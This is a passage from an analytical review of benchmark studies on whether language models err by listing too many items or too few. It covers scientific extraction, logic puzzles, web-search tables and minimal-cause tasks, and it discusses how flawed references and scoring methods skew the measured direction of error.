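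*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, by Tan, D'Souza and Auer, shows how much the direction of error can vary in information extraction. They collected 52 papers on statistical links between variables, nine to eleven from each of five fields: civil engineering, medicine, agriculture, environmental science and social science. Five models answered 26 questions about each group of papers. Some questions asked for one detail, such as the country of each study, and others for linked records with up to five parts. Ten asked for a result across the whole group, such as the number of different variables. For these, the model had to list its evidence from each paper, merge it into a final list, and then give the answer. Tan and colleagues scored the three stages separately.

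### The direction changes with the task

The table shows precision, then recall, when the models read all the papers in a group in one prompt. Study details are the country, sample size and population. Method fields are the statistical methods and variables.

| Model | Single study details | Single method fields | Final lists of study details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9 / 71.3 | 69.9 / 78.6 | 94.8 / 86.9 |
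| Gemma 4 31B | 68.2 / 68.2 | 71.6 / 73.2 | 95.4 / 81.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 76.0 / 76.4 | 66.4 / 71.9 | 81.1 / 78.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66.2 / 68.1 | 61.8 / 69.2 | 68.0 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.9 / 68.1 | 57.7 / 64.7 | 73.7 / 73.9 |

Tan and colleagues calculated precision and recall for each paper and then averaged them separately, so comparing the two gives only an approximate direction.

The near balance on single study details probably has more to do with the questions than with the models. Most papers have one country and one main sample size. If a model gives one answer per paper, each wrong answer replaces a correct one, so the number of items is right even if a third of them are wrong.

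Method fields have no such natural limit. A paper can test two variables or twenty, and it may mention others it doesn't test. All five models had higher recall than precision on these fields, and GPT-5.4 had the largest gap. Tan and colleagues attribute this to extra labels, badly drawn boundaries and methods with little support in the text.

Four of the five models had the opposite problem in their final lists of study details, which contained too few items. Nearly everything on Gemma's lists was correct, but about a fifth of the items that belonged there were missing. The scoring rule may exaggerate this tendency, because it averages only over papers that belong on the list. For example, if the question asks for studies with more than 100 participants and a model wrongly includes one with 80, the rule ignores the extra item.

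### All papers together or one at a time

Tan and colleagues ran every question in two ways. In one, the model read all the papers in a group at once, in a prompt of 107,000 to 176,000 tokens. In the other, it answered the question for each paper separately and then merged the answers in a final call. The table shows results for the final lists about methods, such as a list of every variable. The balance indices are estimates, calculated by treating the averaged scores as pooled counts.

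| Model | Together: precision / recall | Index (est.) | One at a time: precision / recall | Index (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3 / 59.8 | +0.15 | 60.5 / 72.5 | +0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.7 / 49.6 | −0.40 | 65.6 / 71.2 | +0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 45.1 / 39.9 | −0.11 | 61.7 / 57.5 | −0.09 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.4 / 42.1 | −0.17 | 60.5 / 62.9 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.9 / 39.1 | −0.24 | 61.0 / 51.2 | −0.20 |

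Gemma 4 mostly left items out when all the papers were in one prompt. When it read them one at a time, it added items that did not belong more often than it left items out. For every 100 items in the reference, its scores correspond to roughly 22 extra and 50 missing items with all the papers together, and 37 extra and 29 missing with one paper at a time. The model and the questions were the same in both cases, so they do not determine the direction of error on their own.

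All five models shifted towards extra items, but only Gemma and MiniMax-M2.5 went from missing more items than they added to adding more than they missed, and MiniMax did so only narrowly. Tan and colleagues also list GPT-5.4 among the models that flipped, although its recall was already higher than its precision when it processed the papers together.

Most of Gemma's change came before the merging step. In the evidence it extracted from individual papers, recall rose from 52.8 to 71.7 and precision from 62.6 to 69.8, so recall had already overtaken precision. After merging, recall was about the same but precision fell to 65.6, perhaps because some duplicates remained.

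The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input length, because a model that reads papers separately also writes about ten short lists instead of one long one, which gives it fewer chances to stop too early in each. Separate reading doesn't always lead a model to add more items. On single method fields, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's precision from 57.7 to 68.8 while recall stayed at about 65, so the model went from listing slightly too many items to listing slightly too few.

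The study is small, with about ten papers in each group. GPT-5.4 had one run because of its cost, while the other models had three. Gemma's F1 on the method lists varied by at most 0.3 points between runs, so chance variation is unlikely to explain its reversal. The first author wrote the reference alone and checked every paper twice. A variable that the first author overlooked would count as an extra item in both arrangements, which could make all the models seem more prone to over-generation than they are but would not easily explain why Gemma's errors changed direction. A language model judged which items matched, and it agreed with two human judges on 85% of the sampled cases where the humans agreed with each other.

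### Why better lists still gave wrong counts

Reading papers one at a time raised the average F1 of the method lists from 45.6 to 57.4, but the share of correct final answers about methods rose only from 2.2% to 2.7%. A count is right only when the number of extra items equals the number of missing items. If a group of papers has 100 different variables, Gemma's scores imply a list of about 71 when it reads the papers together and about 109 when it reads them separately. The second count is closer, but it is too high instead of too low.

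For study details, average F1 for the lists rose from 78.7 to 83.1, but the share of correct final answers fell from 45% to 33%. For example, when GPT-5.4 counted countries with separate reading, F1 for its evidence rose from 73.6 to 92.1, but F1 for its merged list fell from 92.5 to 75.5. The number of groups it counted correctly fell from three of five to none. Merging may be harder after separate calls because the model could write "USA" for one paper and "United States" for another, then count them as two countries.

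The same list can also be good enough for one statistic but not for another. With separate reading, Qwen3.5-122B had an F1 of 85.6 on the lists it used for both the mean and the median sample size. It got the median right 80% of the time but the mean only 33%. One wrong sample size changes the mean but often leaves the median unchanged. The models had no calculator or code, so arithmetic errors may also explain some of the wrong means.

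### Different models on the same task

Fodeh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EPPCMINERBEN*, gave 13 open models the same extraction task, using 752 messages between patients and medical staff at Yale New Haven Hospital. For each sentence, the model had to label what the writer was doing, such as giving information or taking part in a decision, and copy the shortest phrase that supported each label. The table shows the scores for these phrases, with no worked examples in the prompt and with two:

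| Model | No examples: precision / recall | Index (est.) | Two examples: precision / recall | Index (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.8 / 62.2 | +0.94 | 3.7 / 44.4 | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 / 70.6 | +0.92 | 22.3 / 59.7 | +0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.7 / 89.8 | +0.72 | 74.3 / 84.0 | +0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 / 84.3 | +0.30 | 85.7 / 80.2 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.2 / 78.1 | +0.11 | 75.9 / 78.7 | +0.08 |
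| QwQ-32B | 79.6 / 55.1 | −0.52 | 77.7 / 57.6 | −0.44 |

The smallest models returned the most extra phrases. Without examples, Llama-3.2-1B returned roughly 13 phrases for every phrase in the reference. Llama-3.3-70B found nearly all the right phrases but also returned many others, while QwQ-32B returned few wrong phrases but missed almost half of the right ones.

Fodeh and colleagues describe QwQ as conservative and suggest that its training for reasoning made it so. But they limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, and QwQ writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may instead have run out of space before listing all its phrases. The distilled DeepSeek models also reason and did not list too few phrases, which counts against this explanation, but they may have reasoned more briefly. Without a count of cut-off answers, it is hard to tell whether QwQ was cautious or ran out of space.

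Llama-3.3-70B also gave too many labels, and QwQ too few. The label and phrase scores are not independent evidence of a consistent tendency in each model, because the prompt asked for both in one answer, and a model that adds an unnecessary label also has to supply a phrase for it.

### A trained tagger and GPT-4o

Before language models could follow instructions, extraction usually relied on taggers, smaller models that label every word in a text. *Structured Extraction of Process-Structure-Properties Relationships in Materials Science* (Verma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared such a tagger with GPT-4o at finding materials, properties, manufacturing methods and other entities in abstracts about high-temperature materials. Both were trained on 33 labelled abstracts, so GPT-4o was not working from instructions alone.

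The tagger had a precision of 69.5 and a recall of 61.0, while GPT-4o had 65.8 and 76.0. These scores only roughly indicate the direction of error, because Verma and colleagues counted an entity with the wrong type only as an extra item and one with the wrong boundaries only as a missing item. But their separate error categories confirm the difference. Missing entities were the tagger's most common error and spurious entities its least common, and the order was reversed for GPT-4o.

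Verma and colleagues' tagger was better balanced after they added abstracts from a second area of materials science, with a precision of 74.0 and a recall of 71.6. They conclude that more training data reduces both kinds of error. This is likely, but they also redrew the test set to include the new area, so part of the change may come from different test abstracts. Still, the tagger's tendency to miss entities seems to have been partly a result of limited training data.

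### Possible causes

#### Implicit knowledge

A model that has learned how an experiment normally goes may report steps or details that the text doesn't state. In *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)*, Rathore, Ray and Kumar (2025) tested six models on 1,530 sentences about making zeolites, which are porous crystals used as industrial catalysts. The models had to extract each step, such as "Add" or "Stir", along with details such as the material, temperature and duration.

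Without examples, GPT-5-mini had a precision of 88.9 and a recall of 90.4 for the types of step. For the types of detail, its precision was 52.5 and its recall 85.2. All six models had recall at least 15 points above precision on details. So within a single answer, a model can list about the right number of steps but attach too many details to them.

Rathore and colleagues attribute many of the extra items to models filling gaps from their knowledge of typical procedures, whereas the human annotators recorded only what each sentence stated. One of their prompts warns against a related error. A sentence that begins "The calcined samples" refers to samples already heated to a high temperature, so the model should not list that heating as a step.

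This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't measure it. Rathore and colleagues' example of a filled gap is a model that reported the word "then" as a duration, which looks more like a misreading than background knowledge. They also found that models missed some details that a human expert would infer, so models can add items by using implicit knowledge and miss items by lacking it. A better test would compare ordinary recipes with altered ones that leave out or contradict a usual step.

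#### Span boundaries

A span is the exact stretch of text that a model copies. In one sentence about zeolites, the reference had "stirred" and a model returned "stirred for 15 min", which counts as a substitution under a strict rule. GPT-5-mini's scores for the words that signal a step fit this pattern. Without examples, its precision was 24.7 and its recall 25.0, which are both very poor but nearly equal.

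A wrong entity boundary affects the direction of error only if it changes the number of items. If the reference lists "electron beam" and "melting fusion" as two entities and the model returns "electron beam melting fusion", the model's list is one item short. If the model splits one entity in two, its list is one item too long. Verma and colleagues found that their models made both kinds of error. Before the researchers relaxed the matching rule, partly overlapping spans were the most common error for both the tagger and GPT-4o.

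Llama-3.3-70B had low precision on the hospital messages, so it must have returned phrases that matched nothing in the reference. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that the low precision came partly from copying too much surrounding text. Their scoring makes this unlikely, because it counts any phrase that contains the whole reference phrase as correct, however long.

Too much or too little detail causes a similar problem when items are descriptions. In the study by Tan and colleagues, average F1 for linked study details was 20.7 when only exact matches counted, and 71.3 when scoring also allowed answers with the right core but more or less detail. Many apparent pairs of extra and missing items were therefore the same item described with different amounts of detail.

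#### Long inputs

Gemma's reversal suggests that long inputs lead to omissions. *ArticleMiner* showed a similar change on drug-discovery tables when a multi-stage program replaced a single prompt. Some omissions in long prompts occur because the model fails to answer at all. Before Tan and colleagues repaired faulty outputs, 66 of Qwen3.5-9B's 390 answers contained an empty list when it read all the papers together, compared with 15 of 390 when it read them separately.

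Long outputs can cause omissions too. In *HUGO-CS*, Price, Miller and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to extract experiments, each with 144 fields, on cold spraying, a way of building up metal parts by firing powder at a surface. Answers that a program could not read were most common among the longest ones, and some broke off at the output limit. Other experiments were missing because their results appeared only in figures, which the model did not receive.

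The model's first pass over 3,347 articles found 3,366 experiments. The finished dataset, in which people had labelled 243 of the sources by hand, has 4,383. This suggests that the first pass missed many more experiments than it wrongly added, although Price and colleagues mostly chose articles for hand-labelling because they seemed likely to contain errors.

One of their checks is for omissions. They use a second prompt to get only the number of experiments an article describes and what those experiments measured, which is much easier than filling in 144 fields for each. If the model answers eight and the first pass extracted three, about five are probably missing, and a person reviews the article. Like any comparison of lengths, this check misses substitutions.

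Searching through whole documents can also produce extra items. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, models read two accounts of the same event and extracted the clauses that agreed, conflicted, or appeared in only one account. Gemma-4-31B had an F1 of 87.3 when it only had to judge whether a given pair of clauses conflicted, but 48.6 when it had to find the conflicting pairs itself. Models often found relevant pairs but also returned many incorrect ones.

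An omission from one list can cause an extra item in another. If Gemma fails to match a clause with its counterpart in the other account, it may leave the pair out of the list of agreements and then report the clause as unique. This type of error accounted for 15% of a sample of 300 that the researchers examined by hand.

#### Examples in the prompt

Worked examples usually made models more selective. On the hospital messages, two examples raised Llama-3.3-70B's precision to 74.3 and lowered its recall by a smaller amount. For every 100 phrases in the reference, the model produced about 29 extra phrases instead of 63 and missed 16 instead of 10. With two examples, Llama-3.1-70B went from a moderate excess to a slight shortage, so changing the prompt can reverse the direction of error, just as changing the input can.

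Adding examples did not have a consistent effect. One example lowered Llama-3.3-70B's precision to 55.0, and a second raised it. The four smallest models scored the same with one example as with two on every part of the task. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the second example may not have been included in their input.

The zeolite results are more consistent. Two examples raised precision on the types of detail by 4 to 16 points for all six models and changed recall by less than one point. This might be because examples can show which items the annotators left out, even where the written instructions seem to allow them. Under the instructions, a cooling step can have a container as one of its details, but one example's answer lists no details for "the autoclave was cooled down", although an autoclave is a container.

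Examples did not help some models. On the hospital messages, two examples hardly changed Gemma-2-27B's precision but lowered its recall from 80.2 to 72.6, so the model dropped correct and incorrect phrases in about the same proportion. On the paired accounts, examples reduced Gemma-4-2B's F1 for clauses unique to the first account from 54.7 to 14.8.

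## Listing every valid case and listing only the necessary causes

A program can work out the correct list for a logic puzzle or a simulated machine, so people have much less room to disagree about which items belong in the reference than they do in information extraction. Researchers can also use these tasks to compare two opposite requests, one for every valid case and one for only the necessary causes.

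Suppose a post office hands over a parcel to anyone who shows a passport, with or without the delivery slip. A correct list of every combination of documents that works has two items: the passport alone, and the passport with the slip. If a customer called Dana showed both documents and got the parcel, a correct list of only the documents she needed has one item, the passport.

### Every valid case

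*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 195 logic problems in Chinese, with 922 questions in total. Each problem describes a situation in about 3,300 characters and asks several questions. Some questions ask for a list or count of all the cases the rules allow, while others ask whether something is possible or must be true.

Two AI agents separately translated each problem into formal rules, and a logic solver calculated the reference answers from each translation. A human expert then reviewed both translations with an agent's help, and the researchers released a problem only if the corrected translations agreed. The translating agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were also tested, so any misreading that remained after the review could favour those two models.

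Every model answered the questions three times at its highest reasoning setting, without tools. Accuracy on the individual questions ranged from 67.2% for GLM-5.3 to 92.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sorted the wrong answers into nine categories. Missed cases and added cases together made up 50% to 64% of each model's errors, compared with 12% to 26% for misread rules. The last column of the table shows the error rate on questions with large answers divided by the rate on questions with small ones.

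| Model | Missed cases | Added cases | Balance index | Errors, large / small answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.6% | 27.1% | +0.09 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.4% | 18.4% | −0.41 | about 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.4% | 16.7% | −0.43 | 2.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.0% | 16.8% | −0.45 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 44.6% | 16.2% | −0.47 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 11.8% | −0.56 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.7% | 13.8% | −0.57 | 1.5 |

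Six of the models missed valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added invalid ones. GPT-5.6 Sol made the two errors about equally often. Its percentages are consistent with 199 wrong answers, 45 with missed cases and 54 with added ones, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Claude Opus 5 had a similar number of wrong answers, but they more often involved missed cases. Its percentages are consistent with 187 wrong answers, 78 with missed cases and 22 with added ones, though these figures leave out some problems that Anthropic's service refused to process.

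The balance index here counts wrong answers rather than individual cases. The sorting model assigned each wrong answer to one category, so an answer with both missed and added cases counts on only one side. Zhang and colleagues do not report checking these labels against human judgement, but a general bias in the sorting would not easily explain why GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the other six models.

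They suggest that the models rule out possibilities too early. If each further case gives a model another chance to stop, errors should be more common on questions with large answers (more than six listed cases or a count above 12). This was true of GLM-5.3 and Doubao, but Claude Opus 5 made fewer errors on large answers despite its strong tendency to omit, so answer length can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is limited because questions with small answers may have more complicated rules, and the error rates don't separate missed cases from added ones.

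On the hardest third of the problems, Claude Opus 5 typically wrote 73,400 tokens of reasoning when it got everything right and 9,500 when it didn't. This is consistent with it sometimes settling on an answer before going through all the cases. GLM-5.3 and Doubao, however, reasoned for longer when they were wrong. GLM-5.3 often kept checking after it had drafted a complete answer, writing about 6,800 more tokens on average, but it still missed cases far more often than it added extra ones.

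### Complete lists from the web

All the information needed for a logic problem is in the prompt, but a model that searches the web also has to decide whether it has looked in enough places.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 200 tables to be filled in by search agents, which are models that can run searches and read web pages over many steps. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with its date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows. An agent succeeds only if the entire table is right, so a single missing or extra concert means failure. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each row right, independently of the others, it would complete this table about once in 200 attempts. The best system succeeded on 5.1% of the tasks, and people working alone succeeded on about 20%.

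Unlike a pass rate, precision and recall show the direction of error, and *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reports both for six newer systems on the same benchmark. Precision was higher than recall for all six, whether the scorer counted cells or whole rows, so the tables had more missing content than extra content. For ReAct, a basic method in which one agent alternates between reasoning and searching, cell precision was 82.9 and cell recall was 70.2, which gives an estimated balance index of −0.35.

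SearchOS had a precision of 83.9 and a recall of 79.7, for an estimated index of −0.14. It tracks which table cells are still empty and sends agents to fill them. It beat the best of the other five systems on recall by 5.5 points and the best on precision by 0.1, so it found more of the missing content without adding a larger share of wrong entries. These scores come from the best of three runs, so a single run would probably score lower.

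*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) checks for both early stopping and padding. It uses "hedging" to mean adding doubtful answers in the hope of including the right one, such as answering "Canberra or Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The benchmark has 900 questions, some with a single answer and others with a list. The table shows results for seven of the ten systems tested. The "incomplete" column is what remains after subtracting the three published shares from 100%.

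| System | Exactly right | Complete, with extra items | Incomplete | Nothing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 40.4% | 7.8% | 27.7% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 4.2% | 21.2% | 50.7% |
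| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 71.0% |

Every system gave more incomplete answers than padded ones, but the difference was small for the two strongest. This difference overstates the tendency to omit items, because an incomplete answer can also contain extra ones. The third column counts an answer as padded only if it includes every correct item. Weaker systems seldom managed that, so their low figures there don't show that they rarely add extra items.

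Two failures that Gupta and colleagues describe show how such errors arise. In the first, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that appeared to contain all the data it needed, could not open it, and stopped. Gemini's agent found the same data but went on to other sources and produced a partly correct answer. In the second, a question asked which botanists in a library's collection had never held a particular professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the right botanists but left in those who had held the post. Gupta and colleagues class this as a failure to stop, but it looks more like a forgotten condition, since the model needed to filter its list rather than end its search sooner.

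### Only what was needed

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) asked models for the smallest set of causes behind an event. In its introductory example, a program handles proposed changes to software. Each day it receives two signals: whether the tests passed and whether a reviewer approved the change. The program outputs "proceed" and moves a new change to review only if both signals are positive. Otherwise it outputs "hold". Once a change is in review, the program merges it next and outputs "hold", whatever the signals are.

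On day 1, the tests pass, the reviewer approves, and the output is "proceed". Both signals are necessary, because reversing either one would change the output. On day 2, the tests fail, the reviewer does not approve, and the output is "hold". Neither signal is necessary, because the change was already in review and the output would be "hold" whatever the signals were. The minimal cause is the smallest set of signals that guarantees the output, so it has two items on day 1 and none on day 2. A model that lists the failed tests and the lack of approval as causes on day 2 describes the day accurately but includes two extra items.

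The benchmark uses 1,500 cases based on larger machines with 7 to 69 possible states, and each case has a record of 3 to 15 steps. The prompt gives the model all the rules, the record and the exact test for whether an input was necessary. As a control, the models also had to follow the rules forwards, working out each output and next state. They got 75% to 96% of those steps right, so they could generally apply the rules.

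In the causal task, a step is correct only if the model gives exactly the right set of causes. Holzer and colleagues class a wrong step as overspecified if it contains any unneeded cause, and as underspecified if it lacks needed causes but contains no unneeded ones. More than 94% of the wrong steps from models without extended reasoning were overspecified. The share was lower for DeepSeek R1 (84%) and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning (75%).

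Part of this tendency comes from the questions. Roughly four-fifths of the steps had no necessary cause, like day 2 in the example, and any error on such a step has to be an extra item. The same is true of requests that need no tool. The reasoning models omitted causes much more often on the steps that did have a necessary cause. R1 left out causes without adding any on 38.8% of these steps and V3.2 on 37.8%, compared with about 5% of all steps for each model.

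The next table gives precision, recall and F1 for the steps with a cause, then the balance index for those steps and for all steps. These scores are calculated from individual causes rather than from classifications of whole steps.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Index, steps with a cause | Index, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.2 | 98.4 | 0.65 | +0.97 | +1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9 | 97.8 | 0.64 | +0.96 | +1.00 |
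| DeepSeek V3 | 47.2 | 90.3 | 0.62 | +0.82 | +0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 0.65 | +0.06 | +0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 65.4 | 62.3 | 0.64 | −0.07 | +0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 66.1 | 42.0 | 0.51 | −0.46 | +0.44 |

When scored on all steps, V3.2 with reasoning added more causes than it omitted, but when scored only on steps that had a cause, it omitted more than it added. Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning, added and omitted causes about equally on those steps, so most of its apparent excess of added causes came from steps where the correct answer was empty.

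Classifying whole steps can also be misleading. On a separate, harder set in which every step had a cause, 81% of Sonnet 4.6's steps were overspecified. But its precision was 20.1 and its recall 9.5, so it named only about half as many causes as the reference contained. Many steps must have both included an unneeded cause and missed necessary ones, and the rule counts these as overspecified. DeepSearchQA does the opposite and groups mixed answers with incomplete ones, so the same mixed errors would be classified in different directions in the two studies.

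#### How much the models named, and which causes

For steps that have a cause, precision never exceeded 66.1, while recall ranged from 42.0 to 98.4. Holzer and colleagues conclude that models control how much they output but not whether they select the necessary causes.

The F1 scores give this reading some support. Five of the six are between 0.62 and 0.65, although some of these models named about twice as many causes as necessary and others named about the right number. A model could get a similar score without any causal reasoning by copying the whole condition of the rule that applied at a step, such as "tests passed and reviewer approved". The condition always contains every necessary cause, so copying it finds them all, along with some unneeded ones. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning copied the whole condition on 74% of the steps with a cause.

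Hiding three-quarters of the rules lowered the model's accuracy at following the machine forwards from 80% to 32%, but its accuracy on steps with a cause fell only from 24% to 21%. This suggests the model made little use of the other rules to check what would have happened with different inputs.

Taken literally, though, the conclusion is too strong. If a model had no idea which causes were necessary, shortening its list would remove necessary and unneeded causes in equal proportion, and precision would stay the same. V3.2 allows a direct comparison, because Holzer and colleagues tested it with and without reasoning. The precision and recall figures imply these counts for every 100 necessary causes:

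| | Causes named | Correct | Unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 204 | 98 | 106 |
| With reasoning | 64 | 42 | 22 |
| Random cut to the same length | 64 | 31 | 33 |

With reasoning, V3.2 removed about 80% of the unneeded causes and 57% of the necessary ones. It chose what to drop better than chance but still dropped far too much. Some of the loss came from scoring, because the scorer could not read 22% of these answers and counted them as wrong.

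Reasoning helped V3.2 mainly on steps that had no cause to name. Its accuracy over all steps rose from 3.7% to 79.2%, but its accuracy on steps with a cause rose only from 24.4% to 24.8%. A small Llama model that answered "no constraints" at every step scored 78% overall, so the 79.2% is weak evidence that V3.2 had learned to identify causes.

R1's results are harder to interpret because the published tables disagree. One table shows R1 listing unneeded causes on 48% of its steps with a cause, while another implies that it did so on about 26% of the steps where its answer was readable. Nearly all its answers were readable, so leaving out the unreadable ones can't explain the gap. R1's precision and recall indicate that it adds unneeded causes about as often as it omits necessary ones.

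The wording of a problem can also lead a model to list unnecessary causes. When Holzer and colleagues rewrote one eight-step problem as a story about a failing reactor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from seven correct steps to three and named unneeded actions at the other five. But the story gave different names to identical outputs, so a careful human reader might also have thought those actions mattered.

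### Whether the request explains the direction

At first sight, the two requests produce opposite errors. Most models leave out valid cases when asked to list them all, and models without extended reasoning add unnecessary causes when asked to list only the necessary ones.

A single weakness could cause both errors. Suppose a model asked about the parcel never considers showing the passport alone. It will leave that combination out of the list of everything that works, and it will wrongly include the slip in the list of necessary documents. The more possibilities a model overlooks, the fewer valid cases it finds and the more things it treats as necessary. Similarly, in the study by Chen and colleagues, extra requirements in a test suite shrank the set of programs it accepted. This explanation fits the suggestion that models rule out cases too early, as well as the copied conditions in TempoBench,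 but neither study tested it.

The request does not determine the direction of error, however. When asked to find every valid case, GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were nearly balanced between extra and missing items. When Chen and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter model for every word with a given meaning, its lists were far too long. Holzer and colleagues asked for only the minimal causes. Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained on a mixture of their own problems and mathematics, still left out causes without adding any on 72% of the steps in the harder set.

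The amount of reasoning is probably the most serious confound. All seven models in HyperLogic used their highest reasoning setting, while the strongest tendency to add causes in TempoBench came from models without extended reasoning. The two reasoning models in TempoBench had indices of −0.07 and −0.46 on steps with a cause, both within HyperLogic's range of −0.57 to +0.09. Much of the contrast between the two requests therefore disappears when the comparison includes only reasoning models and questions with something to list.

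The two studies share no models, and the models in HyperLogic are newer. The tasks also differ. A search agent can miss a concert because it never found the right page, while a model can miss a valid case in a logic problem only by reasoning badly.

The units also differ, which can greatly change the score. The index in HyperLogic counts wrong answers, the one in TempoBench counts causes, and the figures for web tables count cells or rows. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) scores the same table in several ways, including by entries found, complete rows and single cells. If an agent listed all 533 concerts with the right dates but got every venue wrong, it would have an F1 of 1 for concerts identified by date, 0 for complete rows and 0.8 for cells.

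A cleaner test would put both requests to the same model about the same machine. In the software example, one request could be for every combination of signals that produces the output "hold" for a new change (there are three), and the other for the signals that were necessary on a particular day. Running both requests with reasoning on and off, and leaving out days with no necessary cause, would separate the effect of the request from the effects of the model, the subject and the empty answers.

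## When the reference or the reviewer distorts the direction

Outside logic puzzles and simulated machines, a person or model usually has to write the reference, and another often reviews the results. Mistakes at either stage can make a model seem to add items when it mostly omits them, or the reverse. The rule for matching items and the treatment of unreadable answers can have the same effect.

### Gaps in the reference

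Suppose a model lists 25 faults that can stop a car from starting, and the reference has 20. Eighteen match, so the model has seven extra items and two missing ones. A mechanic then points out ten more faults that the reference should have included. If the model listed five of them, it now has two extra items and seven missing ones, and its balance index changes from +0.56 to −0.56.

When a reference lacks a valid item, that item counts as extra if the model produced it, and its omission goes uncounted if the model left it out. Either way, the number of extra items minus the number of missing ones comes out one too high. Gaps in a reference therefore always push the measured direction towards over-generation, while items that don't belong in the reference push it towards omission.

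Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, asked models to extract attackers, techniques and software vulnerabilities from reports on 354 cyberattack campaigns. The reference lists only the main items for each campaign, with at most two vulnerability identifiers per report. On 93 test reports, GLM-5.3-Flash returned an average of 15.1 identifiers per report. Its precision was 6.9 and its recall 88.4, which gives an estimated balance index of +0.98.

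To find out what the extra items were, Qian had two language models from other companies label a sample of 360 extracted items of all three types. A third model settled the hard disagreements. The published percentages add up to 100% only when they include items that matched the reference, so the last column recalculates them for the extra items alone.

| Label | Share of all extracted items | Share of extra items |
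|---|---|---|
| In the report, but only as background | 65.6% | 75% |
| Relevant to the attack, but not in the reference | 19.9% | 23% |
| No support found in the report | 1.2% | 1% |
| Other errors and unresolved cases | 0.6% | 1% |
| Matched the reference | 12.7% | – |

About a quarter of the apparent extras were therefore gaps in the reference. Among the extras that a model repeated most consistently over five further runs, the annotators judged 62% relevant to the attack. Someone who checked only these high-confidence items would wrongly conclude that most of the extras in the whole set were gaps in the reference.

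Most of the extras were real mistakes, such as a vulnerability from an earlier attack that the report mentions in passing. An experiment that doesn't depend on the reference supports this. When Qian inserted a sentence about a fake vulnerability and explicitly marked it as unrelated, models still linked it to the attack in up to 26.7% of cases.

The gaps also can't explain the direction of GLM-5.3-Flash's errors. It returned about 14 more identifiers per report than the reference contained, so the reference would have to be missing about 14 relevant identifiers per report for the net difference to be zero.

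Checking the extras corrects only part of the bias, because it can't reveal valid items that both the reference and the model left out. One remedy is to collect the extras from several models and add the valid ones to the reference. An item that one model listed then counts as missing for the models that left it out.

Reference gaps can also create a false trend across models. When Chen and colleagues asked models for every word with a given meaning, recall against WordNet rose from 0.23 for the 3B Qwen2.5 model to 0.58 for the 72B, while precision fell from 0.15 to 0.13. The estimated balance index rises from +0.25 to +0.81, toward over-generation, but some of that rise may come from larger models producing more correct synonyms that WordNet lacks. People would have to judge the extra words to determine how much of the trend is real.

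A narrow reference can hide omissions too. Chen and colleagues first tested model-written test suites on correct programs written by Qwen models. Suites by Qwen2.5-14B that had already accepted one known-correct program rejected 1.0% of these. The same suites rejected 6.4% of correct programs from three other model families, because this second collection contained more kinds of correct program for them to reject wrongly.

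### Scoring the reference against itself

A simple way to check a scorer is to submit the reference as if it were a model's answer. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) did this in *Beyond Questions* for a benchmark in which 20 models list everything they know about a subject, such as a person or an event. A language-model judge measures precision by comparing each listed fact with passages retrieved from the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. It measures recall by checking whether the list covers each reference fact. Another model had extracted these reference facts, an average of 110 per subject, from the article and the web search results.

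The reference facts had a precision of only 64.1% overall, with 91.2% for those from Wikipedia and 56.2% for those from the web. Giordano and Razniewski attribute the low web figure mostly to failures to retrieve the right passage and to noisy or off-topic facts. As a control, they made false facts by swapping details between Wikipedia subjects, and the judge accepted only 2.2% of them. The scorer therefore seldom accepts false facts but rejects many facts in its own reference.

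Retrieval failures make correct facts look like extras. Recall in the same test was 92.9%, so a model that reproduced the reference exactly would appear to over-generate, with an estimated balance index of +0.76. Off-topic facts in the reference make a model that sensibly leaves them out appear to have made omissions. About 85% of the reference facts came from the web, so this effect could be large.

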